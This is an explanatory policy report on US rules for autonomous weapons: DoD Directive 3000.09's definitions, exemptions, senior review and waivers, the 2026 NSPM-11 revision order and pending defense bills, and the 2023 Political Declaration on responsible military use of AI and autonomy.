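# United States Policy on Autonomous Weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the 2023 Political Declaration

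## What is Directive 3000.09, and which weapons does it cover?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's internal policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A reissued version took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update in a memorandum, NSPM-11, but as of early December 2026 there was no public report of a new text.

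A directive is an internal order from the leadership of the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War). This one is not a statute, because Congress did not enact it, or a treaty, because it contains no promise to another country. It binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other body inside the department. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in a 2023 review. No government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control. Congress has also legislated on the notification of waivers under the directive, in a law that AGORA's database of AI legislation lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

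Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the 2012 text. The group's main worry was accidents. The directive is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The listed causes of failure include coding errors, jamming, decoys and human mistakes. The 2023 version allows some risk, because it defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and does not require that the weapon never fire.

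### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive's 2023 glossary calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them without "further intervention by an operator." This category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which can begin an engagement without an operator's approval but allow the operator to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It can still automatically find and track potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target at the end, as long as a person decides what to attack.

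The test is therefore narrower than the everyday meaning of "autonomy", and it does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Gregory Allen gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon even though traditional software is enough for this, while a hypersonic missile that uses AI to optimize its flight path toward a target that a person chose is not an autonomous weapon.

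Most hard cases depend on what counts as a "specific target group". The 2023 glossary describes this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships, rather than a general class or type of target, such as a particular model of tank. If an operator sees a column of tanks and launches a munition that selects which tank in the column to hit, the munition is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same munition over a valley to attack any tank of that model it finds, it is working as an autonomous weapon, even though the hardware and the damage may be identical. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the new text, calls this definition the most significant clarification in it, because the undefined term had caused considerable confusion.

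A weapon's classification also depends on its intended use. "Fire and forget" missiles, which may lock on to a target only after launch, count as semi-autonomous if operators follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification depends on how the crew uses the missile because the missile itself may be unable to tell the intended ship from another one nearby. Scharre cites the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defenses as examples of systems with several modes. Under the 2023 wording, a weapon with any intended autonomous mode does not count as semi-autonomous.

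The directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The directive covers every other weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including weapons that apply non-lethal force. Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, which means approval by three top officials. A semi-autonomous missile must meet the directive's design and testing rules but does not need that review.

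### Human judgment and the "loop"

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people, including some in uniform, believe it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, had said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. Allen responded that Pelini was "simply wrong", and that the policy expressly exempted from senior review some of the applications Pelini thought it forbade. In June 2026 a Defense Department official still told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that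 under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be a fair account of American practice, but the directive does not require it, and neither version of the text contains the phrase "human in the loop".

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase, but it attaches several duties to it. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or return to the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, see its status, and activate or deactivate its functions. The services must certify that operators have been trained on what the system can do, and must teach them its limits under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.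 Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, because the judgment can come earlier. A commander who checks what else in an area might emit a similar signal, then sends a radar-hunting drone there for a chosen hour, has exercised judgment over the use of force even though nobody approves the final dive. The directive's structure supports this reading, because its standard applies to autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without further intervention. If "appropriate" always meant approval of each attack, no autonomous weapon could pass the directive's own review.

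Human Rights Watch considers the standard too weak, objecting in its review that the directive leaves unclear what an appropriate level of judgment is and who decides. It prefers the word "control", which it says covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon in check. The 2023 revision instead deleted several references to control. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the change was for technical accuracy, and that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch's larger complaint is that the directive contains no prohibitions, so even a weapon designed to select and attack people is permissible if senior officials approve it.

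American officials defend the vagueness as deliberate. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level of human judgment varies with the environment in which the weapon operates. Scharre does not defend the phrase at length, but his notes give a reason for it: how a military uses an autonomous weapon can affect its safety and even its lawfulness, so reviewers should consider each weapon in the context of an intended use. This reasoning has some merit. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a crew hunting vehicles near a town may have an hour, so a single rule would suit one of them badly.

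Still, the argument for flexibility explains only why the text fixes no single level of human judgment, not why it lists no factors for choosing one. Tan names several (the weapon's function, the time available, the operating environment, the ways it might fail), and the Pentagon could list them without losing any flexibility. A Senate committee has attempted something similar. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defense bill the committee finished on 10 June 2026 would elaborate the standard by requiring human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how the system selected its targets. In summer 2026 it was uncertain whether the bill would pass. Human Rights Watch is only partly right about who decides. When a weapon goes through senior review, the reviewing officials must verify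 that its design allows appropriate judgment, but for exempt weapons the duty rests mostly with the service that builds and uses them.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch, for all its objections, agrees that the basic structure survived. The main differences from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) are these:

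| Matter | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Person in charge of the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that systems work as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type |
| Supervised defense exempt from senior review | On-site defense of crewed installations and platforms | Also networked defense, and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
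| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its link | Must not select new targets itself | No separate rule |
| AI | No AI principles | Five AI ethical principles |
| Help with the review process | None | Flow chart and working group |

The 2023 text shortens "human operator" to "operator," which changes nothing because both glossaries define an operator as a person. The changes to the exemptions from senior review matter more. The 2012 text exempted a supervised autonomous weapon only if it defended a place or vehicle with people in it. Scharre notes that this kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network. It also adds an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without the other exemption's condition that the weapon be intercepting a sudden or overwhelming attack. Both exemptions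 cover only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people.

Other edits loosen some requirements and tighten others. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both regard "sufficient confidence" as softer than "ensure". The new geographic limit is stricter, and Scharre reads it as barring any weapon that is unbounded in time and space. A less obvious change is the deletion of the lost-link rule, which required armed drones to be designed so that a semi-autonomous weapon on board would not start picking targets if communications failed. The 2023 wording still covers part of this danger, because a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and could no longer count as semi-autonomous. If a drone does so by malfunction, only the general duty to minimize failures applies.

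Human Rights Watch also worries about the new definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, while the 2023 version covers force "against" them. The group thinks a strike that hits its target but wrecks civilian infrastructure nearby might no longer count. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The worry seems overstated, since the 2023 definition, like the old one, explicitly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

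The remaining additions connect the directive to later policy and make it easier to use. The five principles, which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable, the most concrete of these, means that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. The principles apply only to weapons that use AI, and a defense official observed in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) that not all autonomous weapons will use it. The flow chart and the working group address Scharre's complaint to Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one.

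### The 2026 dispute over definitions

Trump's order for an update reopened the question of what an autonomous weapon is. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the definition to cover software. They argue that the directive's test concerns the human's role in targeting, yet people still apply it to drones and munitions. Modern command software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike, and they expect it will soon do so without a human operator in the loop. Under their definition, any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention would count as an autonomous weapon system, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

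Their argument follows the logic of the existing test, but it is unclear which systems it would cover. At one point they write that any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive. This would include software that only recommends targets to an officer, which their own definition leaves out. A new definition of "autonomous" might not settle which systems are covered, because the 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapon systems and takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary.

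Tan would keep the present categories but tighten them. One problem is that some weapons can operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by policy. The defense company Anduril markets its Altius drones as supervised by an operator who can intervene, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Tan also wants the Pentagon to say how its categories apply to "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions. He accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network than in any single weapon, a view close to Bondar and Mande's.

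The lack of a shared vocabulary shows in how these writers discuss the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Tan cites reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The directive's test for autonomy is much easier to meet, and the Harpy met it in the 1990s.

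Tan's best example concerns the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which the 2023 glossary was supposed to fix. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous if they do. The 2023 text partly answers this, since a weapon that cannot complete its engagement within the commander's intended limits must stop or seek further input. But a commander could set those limits wide enough to cover the search, and the glossary has no rule for how long an operator's selection of a group lasts once the group has broken up.

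## How is an autonomous weapon approved, and who can change the rules?

A weapon's classification determines how much scrutiny it gets. A military service can buy a swarm of drones through ordinary procurement if the swarm counts as semi-autonomous, but if it counts as autonomous, some of the Pentagon's most senior officials may have to approve it twice. The procedure described here comes from the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the latest public version as of early December 2026.

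### Which weapons skip senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive exempts four categories:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect installations with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
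- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force (the 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example)

The last three exemptions cover only materiel targets, and the directive gives no guidance on equipment with people inside it, such as an attacking aircraft with a pilot.

An exempt weapon skips the senior review but still needs realistic testing, a legal review and approval through the normal acquisition process. The program should document why the exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run US operations around the world, may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt category. For example, sending a base's defensive interceptor out to hunt enemy vehicles would require the senior approval that the interceptor did not originally need.

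The weak point is that the service that wants the weapon makes the first judgment about whether it is exempt from senior review, and the directive does not require anyone outside the service to confirm that judgment. A service that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which has only an advisory role. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, research, acquisition, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. They must be federal employees or serving troops, so contractors cannot join. The group also helps services find problems before a review and supports the senior officials during one.

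### The two approvals

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials decide each time:

- **Before formal development:** the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest-ranking officer.
- **Before fielding:** the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman.

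All three must approve, so any one of them can stop the weapon.

Formal development begins fairly late. In the largest programs it starts at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product, and in others after a preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore build and test an early prototype without senior review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and this includes prototypes that troops use on operations. A weapon that the Pentagon develops and fields needs approval for both steps, which implies that one it buys ready-made needs approval only for fielding.

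The officials must verify seven things at each stage. The two lists do not match exactly. The second has separate checks on training and on the operator's interface, which appear under human judgment here:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations show that the equipment, doctrine and training allow this; operators have adequate training and a clear interface |
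| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or makes the weapon stop or seek input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
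| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and addresses tampering and cyberattack | The protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Legal review | A preliminary review is complete | A full review is complete |

The first approval rests mostly on designs and plans, and the second on results. Oddly, the second approval has no separate check that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, or that its method of choosing targets accounts for bystanders. The directive's general rules still require tests to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon stays within those limits, and the final legal review should cover some of the danger to civilians. But the officials who clear a weapon for combat do not have to verify the targeting method again, even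 though field tests might show that it works less well than expected from the design.

The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not set any.

An approval covers the weapon that officials reviewed. A later version needs a new review at both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The directive does not define "substantially", a word that matters a great deal for a weapon whose software changes often. Smaller software changes still require tests to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Adding an autonomous mode to a semi-autonomous weapon also requires a review, unless the new use is exempt.

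### Four cases

In summary, the directive's flow chart exempts a weapon from new senior review if it meets any of four conditions: (1) an earlier approval covers it, or its only intended use is semi-autonomous; (2) it is a supervised defense of people against urgent or overwhelming attack; (3) it is a supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles or vessels; or (4) it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The cases below apply the text to simplified examples and are not official rulings.

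When a pilot fires a homing missile at a tracked enemy aircraft, the missile steers itself, but the pilot has selected the individual target. The missile is therefore semi-autonomous and exempt under the first question.

**A supervised ship defense against incoming missiles** is still autonomous even though an operator supervises it, so the first question exempts it only if it already has approval. The second question exempts it because the ship has a crew, the targets are equipment, and the attack leaves little time to respond. The exemption would not apply if commanders wanted to use the same system to search for enemy ships over the horizon, because that would no longer be local defense.

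**An uncrewed vessel defending itself against drones** does not qualify under the second question because nobody is aboard. It qualifies under the third if it is on an operational deployment and an operator can intervene. Supervision is harder to guarantee than on a crewed ship because it depends on a communications link that an enemy will try to jam. If the designers intend the vessel to keep choosing targets after the link fails, the case for calling it operator-supervised is weak.

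A loitering munition is a drone that circles while it searches for a target. One sent to find any tank of a certain model in an area is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. It defends nothing and uses lethal force, so no exemption applies and it needs both approvals. Confining the search to a set area may help it win approval but does not exempt it.

### How often the Pentagon has used the procedure

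Very little is publicly known about how the approval process has been used. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers, and there appears to be no official public count of any of them. Writing in Just Security in July 2026, Noah Tan found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it had not. The directive allows senior officials to authorize such deployments without telling the public, so Tan goes too far in adding that, on a natural reading of the directive, the military does not currently authorize them. Tan thinks Whiplash, a project to create autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce an offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

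Congress should know more than the public does, because section 1066 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defense committees each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The following year's act amended that section to cover legal reviews, according to AGORA.

### Waivers for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may request a waiver, so a service that wants one has to persuade one of the officials who conduct the review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

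A waiver applies only to the senior review. Separate paragraphs of the directive still require rigorous testing, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment, but officials outside the service no longer have to verify that the work was done properly. That may be reasonable in an emergency, though an emergency is also when a service is most likely to cut corners on testing.

Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which added section 130g to title 10 of the US Code, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing one of these waivers. According to AGORA's summary of the law, the notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. The committees cannot veto a waiver, and a weapon could be in combat for weeks before they learn of the waiver. Section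 251 of the defense act for fiscal year 2024 also requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the 2023 version, and a successor could replace it in the same way. The president can also order a revision, as Trump did on 5 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue an update, and called for yearly reviews. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum's policy. NSPM-11 does not specify which definitions, exemptions or review steps should change.

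The wider policy could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It instructs agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervised autonomous weapon could meet that definition without a person approving each attack. The timetable favored speed, because standardized methods for testing national security AI were due 120 days after the memorandum, a month after the deadline for the directive that would presumably rely on them.

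The administration argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed the military's use of AI while rivals kept deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The White House also argues that AI can reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave NOTUS a practical reason for frequent revision, saying that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

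The argument about rivals is serious, but it does not show that Directive 3000.09 slows the United States down. NSPM-11 names no weapon that the review delayed. Early prototypes do not need senior review, many defensive weapons are exempt, and a waiver is available in an emergency. So little information about past reviews is public that outsiders cannot tell whether the process is an obstacle, a formality, or something the services avoid because they misunderstand it.

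Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June about the risks of a hasty update. He asked what would protect troops and civilians if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. He also argued that if an American autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or local civilians abroad, the host country might restrict US access to its bases or airspace. This would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

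In his letter, Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. He had not received a reply when NOTUS interviewed him the week after the letter. Gallego could not identify a safeguard that the Pentagon planned to drop, because no draft was public. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried and told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons in any case.

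By early December 2026 there was still no public sign of a reissued directive. The Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it, and NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex. The department has been more open about a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials want this command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to discuss acquisition powers for it with Congress. If it gains those powers, the directive will need another revision, because the 2023 text does not list such a command among the bodies that submit weapons for senior review.

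NSPM-11 also addresses companies that restrict how the government uses their AI. Such restrictions are central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used in fully autonomous weapons. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which a mission depends. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

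### The defense bills in Congress

Congress could stop the Pentagon from changing some of these rules on its own. Liang reported that the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4784, would write the directive's review process into law, along with a more detailed standard for human judgment. A deputy secretary could then no longer abolish the review by reissuing the directive. The bill would also specify testing criteria, create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

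Much of the Senate text follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The version published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require the Pentagon to categorize autonomous weapons and AI capabilities by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to its personnel and to civilians. Directive 3000.09 has no such categories. The Senate plan depends on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which makes the promise of rigorous testing harder to believe.

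The House approach leaves more to the Pentagon, which would write the detailed rules and could presumably loosen them later. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would direct the department to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies, with new requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditing. The revised policies would also have to cover AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. This is broader than the directive's present scope and would include software that proposes targets to an officer.

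The House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). An attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, with only 50 senators in favor and 46 against. Democrats blocked the bill over the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), and not over the autonomous weapons provisions.

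By early December there was no public report of a later vote on either bill or of a text negotiated between the two chambers. The House version also includes an unrelated measure on voter eligibility, which the chambers would have to settle. Defense bills are often late. Since fiscal year 1977, the annual act has become law an average of 45 days after the start of the fiscal year, and this bill's fiscal year began on 1 October.

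## What did countries promise in the 2023 Political Declaration?

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. In 2023 the United States asked other governments to accept similar practices through the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a two-page text with ten measures and six follow-up pledges. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

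A political declaration is a public statement of what governments intend to do. Unlike a treaty, it is not legally binding, though a state that ignores it risks criticism. In a commentary on the 2023 declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) write that it neither changes the endorsing states' existing obligations nor adds new ones. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks advises the Army's top lawyer on the law of war. International humanitarian law, which the declaration invokes, still binds the endorsing states.

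Under the ten measures, states "should" do certain things. In the six pledges, the endorsing states say what they themselves "will" do, but these are not legally binding either. Endorsing states pledge to:

- implement the measures
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out
- support other efforts toward responsible and lawful use
- continue discussions with one another
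- refine the measures or add new ones
- promote the measures to the rest of the world

### From The Hague to the revised text

The State Department released the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized. Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary of state for arms control, invited "all states" to join, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, describes the declaration as an international version of principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. When the article appeared on 30 October, the United States had not announced any endorsing states.

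Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised version. AGORA dates the final text to 9 November. On 13 November, the United States and 45 other states began implementing the declaration.

### The ten measures

Under Measure A, states should ensure that their military organizations adopt and implement the principles. They should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider how AI could help protect civilians (B). Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons (C). States should also minimize unintended bias (D). The word "unintended" matters because a military may build in some preferences on purpose. Steene and Jenks give the example of a tool for screening promotions that favors people with language skills.

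Under measures E to G, the people involved should exercise appropriate care, and defense personnel should be able to examine and audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind a system. Those who use a system or approve its use should be trained in what it can and cannot do. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.

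Under the last three measures, which are the most technical, military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses (H), undergo rigorous testing throughout its life (I), and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate it (J). In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, then an arms control official at the department, explained that measure H reflected Washington's concern that countries would buy AI applications and use them for tasks they were not designed to do.

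Much of the declaration comes from American policy. Steene and Jenks cite Directive 3000.09's senior review as an example of the oversight in measure C, although the measure specifies no officials, approval stages or power to refuse. Measures E and G resemble the directive's requirements for care and training. Measure I, like the directive, addresses the risk that software changes might degrade critical safety features, and measure J matches the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable".

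The declaration covers far more than the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. Steene and Jenks write that "military AI capabilities" include decision support, intelligence analysis, recruitment and payroll. The declaration therefore covers software that recommends targets to an officer. It has no separate rules for autonomous weapons, so the same ten measures apply to a payroll program and a loitering munition.

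### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the twelve measures of the February version. The table compares them with the November text, using the November lettering.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles (A) | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
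| Law (B) | "Effective" steps to ensure only lawful use | "Appropriate" steps to ensure lawful use; consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior oversight (C) | Covers "all" high-consequence applications | "All" removed; oversight should be effective and appropriate |
| Bias (D) | "Deliberate" steps | "Proactive" steps |
| Care (E) | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgment |
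| Auditing (F) | Auditable methods and data | Transparent to, and auditable by, relevant defense personnel |
| Training (G) | Understand the system's limits | Also reduce automation bias |
| Defined uses (H) | Explicit and well defined | Same |
| Testing (I) | Rigorous, throughout the life cycle | Same in substance |
| Safeguards (J) | Design systems so that they can be deactivated | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
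| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control | No mention |
| Further talks | Continue them, including on exports | Now a pledge; no mention of exports |

*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) considers most of the changes either minor or improvements. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, takes "proactive" to mean that states should address bias before it appears. A simpler explanation is that "deliberate" is the Pentagon's word and "proactive" is NATO's, as the two principles quoted by Steene and Jenks show. Depp also thinks the new auditing measure is stronger because it adds transparency, but Steene and Jenks explain that it gives no access to anyone outside a country's own defense establishment.

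Two changes weakened the text, and Depp discusses neither. The ability to deactivate a system went from a design requirement to an example. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's central standard, was removed, and Steene and Jenks do not explain why. The November text still expects trained people to make "context-informed judgments" and calls for a responsible human chain of command. Neither provision specifically concerns human judgment over the use of force, so the declaration is weaker on this point than the Pentagon's own rule.

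The largest deletion was the commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions. Depp reports that many prospective endorsers did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. The SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) gives the same reason but cites Depp, so the explanation is plausible but rests on one analyst's account.

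The United States kept the commitment itself. It had already made the same promise with Britain and France in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Wikipedia article *Nuclear command and control* quotes a Trump administration diplomat reaffirming it in October 2025. Keeping the clause in the declaration might have strengthened the norm, but it would not have committed any other nuclear-armed state, because the remaining six had not joined the declaration by March 2024.

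### Who endorsed it

Published counts differ because more states kept joining and because some counts leave out the United States. Depp's figure of 31 original signatories probably leaves it out, since 32 were announced on 1 November. In its statement of 13 November, the U.S. State Department (2023) named 45 other states, for a total of 46. A Pentagon news article of 22 November on the website of Joint Base San Antonio gave 47, and the count was 51 by January 2024. It was 54 in March, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Palayer and Bruun's figure of 58, for the end of December 2024, appears to be the latest published count.

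Most of the 46 states in the November 2023 group were European, but it also included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Morocco, Liberia, Libya and Malawi. Ukraine joined later, by March 2024. That month, Breaking Defense noted that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India were absent, and Depp wrote that Israel, Pakistan and NATO ally Norway had not signed either. Dean said the group was open to constructive contributions from any country, including China.

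Israel has not endorsed the declaration, which matters because the declaration covers the kind of AI Israel has used to identify targets in Gaza. Most US allies have endorsed it, but none of the United States' main military rivals have.

### What the endorsing states have done

The State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that 46 endorsing governments and 14 observers attended. They set up three working groups, which between them covered every measure except A:

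- **Assurance (H to J):** led by the United States and Bahrain
- **Accountability (E to G):** led by Canada and Portugal
- **Oversight (B to D):** led by Austria

The working groups' task was to share good practice and develop technical standards. At the meeting, a Pentagon official demonstrated the online Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps officials apply the department's AI principles. The toolkit is a concrete published measure, but the Pentagon released it in 2023, before the working groups existed.

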